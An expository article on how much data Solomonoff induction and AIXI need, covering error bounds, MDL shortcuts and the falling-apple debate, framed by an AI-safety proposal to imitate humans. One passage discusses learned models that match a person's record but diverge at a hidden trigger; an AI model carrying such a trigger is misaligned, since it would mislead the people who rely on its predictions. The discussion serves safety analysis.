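# How much experience Solomonoff induction and AIXI need: predicting people, acting in the world, and the comparison with practical learners

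## Two ideal learners and the question of how long they must learn

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It assumes only that some computer program, perhaps one that uses random numbers, could have produced the data. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the method to choosing actions in an unknown world so as to collect as much reward as possible. No computer can run either one, but theorists use them as idealisations of a learner that has unlimited computation and is limited only by its experience.

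Such idealisations are useful for reasoning about how much experience of people a learner would need before it could predict what they do, and how much before it could achieve anything among them. Both amounts are measured in timesteps. In each timestep, the learner receives an observation and, if it is an agent, also takes an action.

### Predicting a sequence

A predictor in this theory receives symbols one at a time and, before each one arrives, gives a probability for every symbol that could come next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference fits this format. Tomorrow's weather is the next item in a sequence of daily weather. Labelling photographs fits if the sequence alternates photographs with their labels, so that the predictor has to forecast the label that follows a new photograph. For a person,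 the sequence could record what appeared on a screen and what the person typed in reply, and the predictor would forecast the typing.

A Bayesian predictor starts from a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and each has a starting weight, called its prior. When a symbol arrives, the predictor multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Its own forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes the weight of a hypothesis ν after the data x as

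$$w(\nu\mid x)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)},\qquad \xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

A hypothesis that gave the data a high probability gains weight relative to the others, and any hypothesis that gave probability zero to something that then happened is permanently ruled out.

This leaves open which hypotheses belong on the list and how much weight each should start with. Solomonoff's answer was to put every program on the list and to let the weight fall with the program's length. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if it has the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

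$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. A string's complexity depends somewhat on the choice of U, but the difference between two machines never exceeds the length of a program that translates between them.

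The universal mixture is the weighted average that results when every program counts and every extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The probability it gives to a string x is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\ U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}.$$

The weights come from running U on a program chosen by coin flips. The first |p| flips spell out the program p with probability 2^(−|p|), so M(x) is the probability that a random program produces output beginning with x. The predictor calculates the probability that the next symbol is a by dividing M(xa) by M(x).

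Suppose the data are 010101, and suppose that only three programs exist, with invented lengths of 8, 10 and 15 bits.

| Program | Length | Share of weight at the start | Share after 01 | Next bit after 010101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 bits | 79.5% | 0% | (refuted) |
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 19.9% | 97% | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 1 forever | 15 bits | 0.6% | 3% | 1 |

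The shortest program has the most weight at first, so the predictor assigns a probability of almost 80 per cent to a second 0. The next bit is a 1, which eliminates that program. One of the two remaining programs is five bits shorter than the other and therefore has 32 times the weight. The next four bits don't change this ratio, because both programs print the same ones. The programs differ on the seventh bit. The predictor assigns a probability of 97 per cent to a 0, and either bit will eliminate one of the programs. What the predictor learns therefore depends less on how many symbols it has seen than on how many of them distinguished between the surviving programs.

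People are not as regular as that, so the mixture must also cover sources that involve chance. Consider a 5-bit program that copies the rest of its input to its output. To print 010101, it needs those six bits as further input, for a total of 11 bits and a weight of 2^(−11). This equals 2^(−5), the weight of a fair-coin hypothesis, times 1/64, the probability a fair coin gives to those six tosses. More generally, Leike reports that the sum over programs is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over all sources whose probabilities a program can compute (or at least approximate from below), where each source ν has a starting weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

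Rathmanner and Hutter connect the construction with two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. A Solomonoff predictor keeps every program that fits the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. If some computable hypothesis gives the true probabilities of what a person will do, the predictor includes that hypothesis from the start, and the hypothesis's complexity limits the total error the predictor can make.

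### Acting in an environment

An agent has to choose actions as well as forecast. At timestep t it takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The environment is whatever returns percepts in response to the agent's actions. The theory describes it by a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes the agent and environment as two machines that read each other's output, each with a private work tape.

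Most of the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes that the environment has a manageable number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. AIXI's setting makes neither assumption. The next percept may depend on anything in the history, including a remark the agent made a year ago. This is necessary if the environment is to contain people. The same person can therefore be either the policy to be learned or part of the environment. A learner that imitates Anna has to learn her policy, whereas an agent that works alongside her has to learn an environment that includes her.

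The model puts the agent outside its environment, able to affect it only through actions. Leike notes that this is accurate for a chess program but often false for a machine in the real world, which is part of the world it acts on.

An agent that maximises reward also needs a horizon, which fixes how far into the future rewards count. The simplest horizon is a last timestep m. Discounting is more common, and gives each timestep's reward a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. With a fraction of 0.99, 99 per cent of the total weight falls within the next 459 timesteps, so later rewards matter little to the agent.

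If the agent knew its environment, it would only have to plan. AIXI does not know it, so it puts a universal mixture in the environment's place. The programs in this mixture read the agent's actions as input and print percepts, and again each has a weight of 2^(−|p|). With a last timestep m, AIXI chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{p:\ U(p,\,a_{1:m})\text{ begins with }e_{1:m}}2^{-|p|}.$$

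The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum concerns one complete course of events up to timestep m, made up of everything that has already happened and one possible future. It adds up the weights of all programs that would return exactly those percepts in response to exactly those actions. The bracket contains the reward still to come in that future. The remaining sums run over the percepts, which the agent does not control, and each "max" picks the best action given what the agent would have seen by then. AIXI therefore takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected future reward, where the expectation relies most on short programs that fit everything seen so far. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each timestep, looking twenty timesteps ahead means considering about a trillion futures.

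The two ideals rely on the same kind of mixture but learn differently, because a predictor receives the same data whatever it forecasts, while an agent's choices affect what it sees. In the example above, where two programs survived, a predictor will see the seventh bit and drop one of them. But if the bit lies in a closed box, and opening the box reduces the agent's reward, an agent that is 97 per cent sure of the contents may sensibly leave it shut. Its 3 per cent doubt will then remain however long it lives. Leike makes the general point that an agent learns to predict correctly what follows from its own policy, but gets no evidence about actions it does not take. If it wrongly believes that another policy would do worse, it may never try that policy and so never discover the mistake. Similarly, someone who has only ever emailed a colleague knows how the colleague answers email, but may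 not know how the colleague responds in other settings.

### Why anyone uses ideals that no computer can run

Neither ideal is computable. Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which of the programs still running will eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine that. Running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that print x gives estimates that approach M(x) from below, but it never shows how much is missing. AIXI is even harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not even "limit computable", which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. One obstacle is ties, since it is hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts any action close enough to the best avoids this obstacle and,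 with a suitable definition of value, is limit computable, though still far from practical.

The reason to study them anyway is that they show what remains difficult when computation is unlimited. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because a machine could search every line of play, while driving a car or surviving in nature would stay hard. The rules of chess are known in advance, but a learner has to get the rules of traffic from experience. Studying an ideal learner isolates this need for experience and lets us measure it in timesteps.

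Solomonoff induction is a better yardstick for learning than AIXI is for acting. Leike calls Solomonoff's framework a gold standard for learning but says AIXI is not one for acting, because how well AIXI does depends heavily on the universal computer used to set its weights. Leike prefers to treat AIXI as a description of a very capable agent that leaves out the details of how the agent learns and plans, rather than as a blueprint for building one. Neither ideal sets a strict minimum on how much experience a learner needs. A learner built with facts about people may need less data than a Solomonoff predictor, which starts from program length alone.

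### The size of a timestep and the question of 2019

The theory does not fix how long a timestep lasts or how much happens in it. Leike gives the example of a robot that moves its motors and reads its cameras, and concedes that cutting a continuous world into steps may seem unnatural, though the robot's electronics do so anyway. A timestep may be a keystroke, a video frame or a whole page, as long as the number of possible actions and percepts is finite. A thousand pages of 2,000 characters each are a thousand timesteps if counted by the page and two million if counted by the character, though they contain the same information. For an agent, the choice also changes the task, because it can respond only once per timestep, so an agent that acts by the page cannot change course halfway down. The choice also affects how far ahead a horizon reaches. A horizon of 459 timesteps covers a few minutes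 of typing if each timestep is a keystroke, or a fairly long book if each is a page. A number of timesteps therefore means little without its unit, and a comparison between two learners is fair only if both count in the same unit.

The comparison between imitating people and acting among them comes from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. In 2019 the AI researcher Michael Cohen posted a proposal there under the title *Just Imitate Humans?*. Put a group of people in a house with a computer, Cohen suggested, record what they see and what they type, and train a predictor on the record until it can stand in for them. Cohen wondered whether many such imitations, running much faster than people, could do enough to keep anyone from building a dangerous superhuman AI. (Whether the imitations would themselves be safe is a separate dispute, in which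 Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend them.)

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, doubted that the imitations would arrive in time. Dai argued that a safe imitation must be accurate, which takes a lot of specific and expensive data, while a dangerous agent might need only a rough model of people. Cohen thought the two tasks were about equally hard, because modelling the world requires modelling the people in it, and modelling people requires modelling their beliefs about the world. They argued for some time about realistic systems before Cohen restated the question in idealized terms, asking whether a Solomonoff predictor needs more timesteps to learn to imitate people than AIXI needs to learn to act effectively among them.

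## How many mistakes a Solomonoff predictor makes

The theorems about Solomonoff predictors limit the total error over an unlimited future to K, the Kolmogorov complexity of whatever produces the data. They do not directly give the number of timesteps that learning takes. Dividing this total by a number of timesteps gives an average error, which is the closest the theory comes to a general answer.

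### Wrong guesses when the data follow a fixed rule

Suppose that the data involve no chance, so that some program of K bits prints the sequence exactly. Let the predictor turn its probabilities into guesses by always naming the likelier of the two possible next bits. The programs still in play are those whose output has matched everything so far, and at the start their weights add up to at most 1. When a guess turns out wrong, every program that printed the guessed bit drops out, and those programs held at least half of the remaining weight. After one mistake at most half the weight is left, after two at most a quarter, and after m mistakes at most 2^(−m). The true program never drops out, so the remaining weight never falls below that program's own weight of 2^(−K). Therefore

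$$2^{-K}\le 2^{-m},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad m\le K.$$

A rule that takes 100 bits to write down costs the predictor at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs.

The actual number of mistakes is often much lower than the limit. In the earlier example with three programs, suppose the true program is the 15-bit one, which prints 01 three times and then 1 forever. The predictor guesses wrongly only on the second and seventh bits. It makes two mistakes, although the limit allows 15, because each mistake removes far more than half of the weight.

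Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give the matching result for a predictor that states probabilities instead of guessing. The probabilities it assigns to the wrong symbol, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K. For binary data, Chernov et al. regard a limit of this order as the best one can expect, since the predictor can learn at most one bit about the source from each bit it sees. A larger alphabet doesn't improve the guarantee, because the sequence may use only two of its symbols.

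### Excess loss when the data involve chance

Counting wrong guesses is a poor test when the source is partly random, as people seem to be, because even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would often guess wrong. Theorists therefore score a predictor by the probability p it gave to the symbol that occurred. Its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and about ten bits if p was 1/1,000. Its excess loss is its loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

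Suppose Anna answers yes to a question with probability 0.8, and the predictor gives yes a probability of 0.5. The predictor loses 1 bit whichever answer she gives. The informed predictor, which gives yes a probability of 0.8, loses 0.32 bits if she says yes and 2.32 bits if she says no. The uninformed predictor therefore does better when she says no, but on average it loses 0.28 bits more than the informed one.

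The limit on the total follows from one fact about the universal mixture. Call the true source μ and its complexity K. The mixture contains μ with a weight of 2^(−K), and the other hypotheses can only add to the sum, so for every string x

$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K}\mu(x).$$

(These formulas leave out a constant that depends only on the universal computer.) The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over timesteps:

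$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{M(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\;=\;\log_2\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\;\le\;K.$$

Each term on the left is the excess loss at one timestep. The inequality holds for every n, so the total over the entire future is at most K bits. A single term can be negative, as when Anna says no. Its expected value under the true probabilities is never negative, so expected gains at one timestep cannot offset a large expected error at another.

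The derivation doesn't depend on μ being the true source. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the same kind of inequality for any computable predictor in place of μ, on any sequence. This is useful because nobody knows whether human behaviour has computable probabilities. Even if it doesn't, the Solomonoff predictor does at most K bits worse than the best computable model of a person, where K is now the complexity of that model.

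One may still want to know how often the predictor guesses wrong. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two predictors that both name the likelier bit at each timestep, one going by the universal mixture and the other by the true probabilities. If the informed predictor expects to make E errors over some stretch of data, the Solomonoff predictor expects to make fewer than

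$$E+H+\sqrt{4EH+H^2},\qquad\text{where } H\le K\ln 2.$$

If K = 1,000 and an informed predictor is wrong a quarter of the time, it makes 250,000 errors over a million timesteps. The formula allows the Solomonoff predictor about 27,000 more, or 11 per cent. Over 100 million timesteps, the informed predictor makes 25 million errors and the formula allows about 264,000 more, or 1 per cent. The extra errors may keep accumulating, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of unavoidable errors.

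The total excess loss has a fixed limit but the number of extra errors does not, because guessing the less likely bit in a near-tie adds very little loss. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.51 and the predictor puts it at 0.49, the predictor guesses 0. This raises its error rate by 2 percentage points but adds only about 0.001 bits of excess loss. A limit of 1,000 bits would allow more than 800,000 timesteps like that.

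Noise has the same effect in a betting game that Hutter analyses. A dealer has two dice, one with four black and two white faces and the other with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed secret rule. A player pays $3 a round and receives $5 for naming the right colour. A player who knew the rule would be right two-thirds of the time and earn 33 cents a round on average. A player who follows the Solomonoff predictor and always names the likelier colour comes out ahead after at most about 229 rounds per bit of the rule, or about 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit rule. It can take this many rounds because each roll reveals little about which die the dealer chose and the profit margin is thin.

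A player who instead named black with the same probability that black would come up would be wrong four times in nine, and so would lose money even if they knew the rule. An imitator of humans does choose its actions this way, by sampling from its predictions. This is not a defect, because an imitator has to reproduce how often a person does each thing rather than win bets.

### Mistakes can come late

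The bound limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. Chernov and colleagues use a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. A program for this sequence has to specify l and add a few instructions, so the sequence's complexity is about K(l). If l is a billion, K(l) is small, because a short expression such as 10⁹ specifies it. During the run of zeros, the predictor becomes almost certain that the next bit will be another zero. Chernov and colleagues prove that when the first 1 arrives, the predictor loses at least about K(l) bits in a single timestep, which is nearly all the loss the bound allows.

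Changing 10⁹ to 10¹⁰⁰ makes the program only slightly longer but delays the switch beyond any learner's lifetime. Short programs can specify numbers so large that no computable function of K gives a time by which the mistakes must end. If the data are independent tosses of one biased coin, the error after n tosses typically shrinks like 1/√n, but Chernov and colleagues note that no useful guarantee of this kind exists for a particular timestep once the mixture covers every computable source. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* defines successful prediction as requiring that the errors stop at some point, though we might not know when.

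Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, show that the expected number of timesteps at which a predicted probability is off by more than ε is at most K ln 2/ε². For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 69,000 timesteps. They add that the bound does not establish how quickly predictions improve, because the errors need not shrink steadily.

Before the switch, "zeros forever" and "a billion zeros, then ones" fit the data equally well, and seeing more zeros doesn't help tell them apart. The same can happen with hypotheses about people. Two programs may both reproduce everything Anna has typed, but one then continues as Anna would, while the other stops matching her next March, or the first time a certain word appears on the screen. No past observation counts against the second program. It may well be longer, since it has to contain the date or the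 word, but a simple trigger takes few bits to specify.

The bound limits how often such programs can mislead the predictor. When the sequence is deterministic, giving 99.9 per cent probability to a wrong symbol adds about 10 bits to the predictor's total loss, so with K = 1,000 it can happen at most 100 times. But these mistakes all count equally, whether the wrong symbol is a typing error or the last keystroke of a bank transfer, and they can come at any time. The bound is therefore a weaker assurance than it first appears for an imitator whose outputs have consequences.

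The predictor can also stop making mistakes without ever finding the true program. If two programs print the same infinite sequence, their relative weights never change. It takes hundreds of billions of tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 from one that does so with probability 0.500001, and until then it hardly matters which one the predictor gives more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that only the predictions matter for making decisions, not the models behind them. The theorem is not enough for someone who wants to inspect the model, for instance to check that it contains no hidden trigger.

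### From a total to a number of timesteps

The total excess loss never exceeds K bits, so the average over the first n timesteps is at most K/n, and K/e timesteps are enough to bring it down to e bits per timestep. The table uses an invented source of a million bits. Its last column applies to yes-or-no predictions and comes from an inequality in Hutter's proof that uses the excess loss to bound the squared gap between two probabilities.

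| Average excess loss, e | Timesteps that suffice, K/e | Average gap between predicted and true probability is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 10 million | 19 percentage points |
| 0.01 bits | 100 million | 6 percentage points |
| 0.001 bits | 1 billion | 2 percentage points |

Making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many timesteps. Halving K, on the other hand, only halves the number.

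This conversion bounds only the average expected excess loss over the first n timesteps, which is at most K/n. The expected excess loss at timestep n or n + 1 may be higher. Because K/n is an upper bound, a predictor may need far fewer than K/e timesteps.

The value of e also depends on the unit. The limit on total excess loss is essentially the same whether the predictor reads by the character or by the page, because the probability of a page is the product of the probabilities of its characters. With K at a million bits and a record of a billion characters, the average excess loss is at most 0.001 bits per character, or 2 bits per page of 2,000 characters. That leaves room for a noticeable difference somewhere on most pages, even though the per-character figure sounds like near-perfect prediction.

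### Following only the most probable hypothesis

Keeping every program that fits takes a lot of computation. A natural shortcut is to keep only the program with the highest weight given the data and use its predictions. Statisticians call this choice the maximum a posteriori estimate, and it is closely related to the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Poland and Hutter observe that much of machine learning works roughly this way, since training a neural network with a penalty on complexity amounts to searching for one good hypothesis, which is then used for every prediction.

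The shortcut of following only the most probable surviving program loses the K-bit limit. When the data involve no chance, the predictor switches programs only after a mistake, and that mistake may eliminate just one program, whereas a mistake by the mixture eliminates at least half of the weight. Every program the predictor follows before reaching the true one weighs at least as much as the true one, 2^(−K). Since the weights sum to at most 1, there are at most 2^K such programs, including the true one, so the predictor makes fewer than 2^K mistakes.

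Poland and Hutter show that errors on this exponential scale can actually occur, so the figure is not just a weakness of the proof. In one example, 1,024 hypotheses have equal weights, so each has a complexity of 10 bits. The true one predicts ones forever. Each of the others predicts ones before some timestep and zeros from then on, with one such hypothesis for every timestep from 1 to 1,023. Every new 1 refutes exactly one rival. A predictor that follows a single hypothesis, and breaks ties in the worst way, adopts at each timestep the rival that is about to fail and so makes 1,023 mistakes in a row. The version that Poland and Hutter analyse, which compares the best explanation of a 0 with the best explanation of a 1, does little better. It gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each for all 1,023 timesteps.

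The mixture does well on the same data, with a total loss of 10 bits. At the first timestep, 1,023 of the 1,024 hypotheses predict a 1, and a large majority continues to do so almost to the end. If the complexity were 20 bits instead of 10, the mixture's loss would be 20 bits, while the other predictor could be wrong more than a million times.

The worst case need not be typical. Poland and Hutter also describe a class of biased coins for which the single-hypothesis predictor again has a total error of order 2^K, but the error is spread so thinly over time that they call the predictor's behaviour tolerable in practice. They cite results that guarantee a rapid decline in error when the data are independent draws from one distribution and the weights fall off quickly enough. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold beyond independent draws, and their example with the 1,023 rivals shows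 that some further assumption is necessary. These favourable results do not cover a person's typing, because what someone types next depends heavily on what came before.

Prediction from the single shortest program has another weakness that affects imitation. According to *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, such a predictor converges on deterministic sequences, but the proof of fast convergence covers only the symbols that occur. The probabilities of the other symbols can take much longer to settle, and an imitator that samples its actions will sometimes choose one of those symbols.

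This matters for any scheme like the one in *Just Imitate Humans?*, where imitations run much faster than people. A single fixed policy is attractive there because it takes far less computation to run than a mixture of all the policies that fit the record. But the K/e estimate of how much data is needed comes from a theorem about the mixture. For the single policy, the corresponding worst case has 2^K in place of K, which is too large to be a useful limit in practice even for a source of 100 bits.

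### The choice of universal computer

All these limits depend on K, which differs between two universal computers by at most the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of 2,000 bits hardly changes the estimate for a source of a million bits, but it is 100 times as large as a source of 20 bits.

This reassurance holds only if the two computers are chosen before looking at the source. Sterkenburg points out that if the sequence is fixed first, one can then choose two computers on which its complexities differ by any amount. One universal computer might have a built-in instruction, one bit long, that reproduces Anna's typing habits. On that computer K for Anna is about 1. Another might add a billion bits to every program that behaves like Anna. Nobody would choose either, but nothing in the theory rules them out, so a figure for a person's complexity is meaningful only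 relative to a computer chosen without special knowledge of people, such as an ordinary programming language. If the source is computable, predictors built on different universal computers each converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them there are sequences on which their predictions never settle on the same values.

Sterkenburg also doubts that a preference for simplicity explains the predictor's success. The derivation above needed only that the true source has some positive weight w. Any other assignment of positive weights gives the same result with log₂(1/w) in place of K, so in Sterkenburg's view the predictor succeeds because it includes every hypothesis, and Occam's razor adds nothing clear. This seems right as an explanation of why the predictor eventually converges. But the weights still affect how many timesteps it needs,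 because log₂(1/w) sets the bound on its total error. Two predictors that both converge may differ a thousandfold in the experience they need, depending on the initial weight each gave the right hypothesis.

Another objection is that no computable predictor can match this guarantee for all computable sequences, including any program designed to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg presents a simple version of the argument, which comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build an infinite sequence by repeatedly computing the probability it gives to each possible next bit and appending a bit to which it gave at most one half. The sequence is computable, since this procedure generates it, but the predictor loses at least one bit at every timestep. The K-bit limit is therefore a theorem about the ideal predictor, and it applies to a real learner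 only if someone separately shows that the learner does well on the kind of data in question.

### What earlier data are worth

A predictor rarely meets a person with no other experience behind it. Chernov and colleagues ask how much loss remains once the predictor has already seen some data x. Their answer uses conditional complexity, written K(μ|x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it receives x as input. If x has l symbols, the total expected excess loss from then on is at most about

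$$K(\mu\mid x)+K(l)\ \text{bits}.$$

They illustrate the gain with a sequence that repeats one picture forever. A random image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors. Yet any sensible predictor should expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Under the new bound, the remaining loss is a small constant once the first picture is part of x, because a very short program can describe the rest by repeating that picture.

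The term K(l) adds at most roughly 60 bits after a billion timesteps. The bound includes it because the past can be misleading. If a fair coin happens to land heads a thousand times in a row, the predictor becomes nearly certain of heads and then predicts the next flips badly, even though a fair coin is a very simple source. The sequence that switches from zeros to ones after l timesteps is another example, because the predictor loses about K(l) bits at the switch, however large l is. Chernov and colleagues also prove a second bound, which uses a slightly different conditional complexity and replaces the length l with a measure of how untypical the past was for its source. For typical data, that extra term is small and does not grow with time.

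For predicting people, the K in K/e should therefore be the complexity that remains after everything the predictor has already seen. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing one person takes a million bits from scratch, but only 10,000 bits given a large library of other people's writing. Reaching an average excess loss of 0.01 bits would then take at most about a million timesteps of that person's behaviour instead of 100 million. Reading the library also takes timesteps, but the library already exists, while every timestep of new behaviour requires somebody to sit at the keyboard.

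## How little data could be enough

The K-bit limit is an upper bound on how much experience a Solomonoff predictor needs. The size of the observations gives a lower bound. An observation with 2^b possible values supplies at most about b bits of evidence, so a learner that has to single out one K-bit hypothesis needs at least roughly K/b timesteps.

### Evidence per timestep

The argument is a matter of counting. Suppose there are 2^K hypotheses, all equally likely, and the learner names one of them after n observations of b bits each. Only 2^(nb) different records are possible, and the learner names one hypothesis for each, so at most 2^(nb) hypotheses ever get named. Its chance of naming the true one is therefore at most

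$$\frac{2^{nb}}{2^{K}}=2^{\,nb-K}.$$

With 10 bits too few, the chance is at most about one in a thousand. It stays negligible until n gets close to K/b.

For the invented source of a million bits, this floor is a million timesteps if each observation is a single bit, 125,000 if it is an eight-bit character, and 63 if it is a page of 2,000 such characters. With single-bit observations, the K/e estimate was that 100 million timesteps are enough for an average excess loss of 0.01 bits. That is 100 times the floor, although the floor is for identifying the source and the estimate is only for predicting it.

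Most observations supply much less than b bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, notes in *That Alien Message* (2008) that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. It may eliminate more by luck. If hypotheses with 90 per cent of the weight predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0, a 0 would refute the 90 per cent, but the predictor gives that only a 10 per cent chance. The expected reduction is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent of the weight. Bits on which all the hypotheses agree eliminate nothing, so a 400-megapixel camera is little use with the lens cap on.

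In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky applies the counting argument to a scientist. Picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, and a test worth only 20 bits would leave about a hundred candidates. When asked what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations went against general relativity, Einstein replied that the theory was correct. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the equations, or he could not have got them right. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who think they are right are wrong, and that Einstein may just have been the lucky one. This is consistent with the formula, because if a thousand theorists each guess with 10 bits too little evidence, about one of them can be right. The minimum therefore applies to learners that have to succeed reliably.

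### Predicting before identifying

Useful predictions can come long before K/b timesteps, because hypotheses that differ in many ways often agree about what happens next. Suppose a machine has 20 hidden switches. Learning all their settings takes 20 bits. But if one switch controls what the machine does on ordinary days, and each of the others matters only in some rare event, observing a single ordinary day is enough to predict what the machine will do on nearly all other days.

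A reader commenting on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes the same point about physics. A reasoner could consider millions of theories, nearly all of which imply that objects fall, and act on their weighted forecast without settling on any theory of gravity.

How much sooner prediction comes than identification depends on the source. In the earlier example of a random picture repeated forever, the two take equally long, because the first half of the picture doesn't help predict the second, and the predictor has to guess until it has seen the whole picture once. A person is probably like this only in part. Much of what Anna types follows from English spelling, on which almost all plausible hypotheses about her agree, but her answer to a marriage proposal may depend on things that her ordinary typing doesn't reveal.

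### The apple and the webcam

*That Alien Message* is the best-known attempt to imagine a reasoner that needs close to the minimum amount of data. In the story, stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit per second, on an Earth where people as smart as Einstein are common. After six or seven weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture-like grid. They have ten years to study it before the next one. They narrow the explanations to two theories, that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that a simple grid-based program generated it. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to confirm the five-dimensional space. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

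Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's mechanics. He adds that it might even guess the theory from one frame showing a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky's claim depends on a prior that favours simple hypotheses, and on the premise that the laws of physics are simple. He appeals to Solomonoff induction to show how far the theoretical limit lies beyond human performance. The claim also depends on what "under consideration" means. A Solomonoff predictor has every computable hypothesis on its list before the first frame, so in the weakest sense the claim is true before the predictor has seen the apple. The claim is interesting only if it means that general relativity ends up with a substantial weight, or at least a high rank.

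titotal (2023) reads it that way in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, argues that a film of falling apples is if anything evidence against Newtonian gravity. Newton's theory implies that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, while a gentle breeze pushes several billion times as hard. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller because the calculation omits a division by the apple's mass, but the argument still holds.) To measure such an attraction in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

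The film also fits explanations other than Newton's. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert the same pull on everything, or objects might speed up downwards unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. In titotal's view, Occam's razor counts heavily against that.

### What three frames contain

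A calculation can test how much of this is true. It assumes uncompressed webcam video of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel and 30 frames per second. Each frame has about 7.4 million bits, so three have about 22 million. It also assumes a view 2.4 metres high, so each pixel covers 5 millimetres.

Very few of those bits concern the fall. If the learner can locate the centre of the apple to a tenth of a pixel, recording its position takes about 25 bits per frame, or 75 bits for all three. About 50 of those describe where the apple was at the start and how fast it was moving. That leaves at most about 25 bits on how its velocity changed, or one in every 900,000 bits in the three frames. Tracking the apple's rotation might add a few dozen more.

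Under gravity, the apple should move about 2.2 pixels further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. The learner can measure this difference to within about a quarter of a pixel.

| Hypothesis | Extra movement in the second interval | After three frames |
|---|---|---|
| The apple moves at constant speed | 0 pixels | Ruled out |
| The apple accelerates downwards at a constant rate | 2.2 pixels | Fits |
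| The Earth attracts it by Newton's inverse-square law | The same to within 0.00000002 pixels | Fits |
| General relativity | The same as Newton's to within 0.000000002 pixels | Fits |

The three frames are enough to tell a falling apple from a drifting one and to estimate its acceleration to within about 11 per cent. They can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. A fourth frame would be the first test of that, as the fourth grid was in the story. The frames also can't separate the last three hypotheses in the table, so the ratios between their weights stay the same as in the prior. If general relativity took 100 bits more to write down than Newton's law, it would have 2^(−100) times the weight of Newton's law both before the first frame and after the third.

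More film of the same kind would not change this. As titotal points out, you would learn nothing from frame 2,001 that you had not learned from the first 2,000. The differences between Newton's and Einstein's theories that astronomers could measure were a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and a tiny bending of starlight near the Sun, and neither is visible in a film of a falling apple.

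### Whether relativity is simple enough to be in the running

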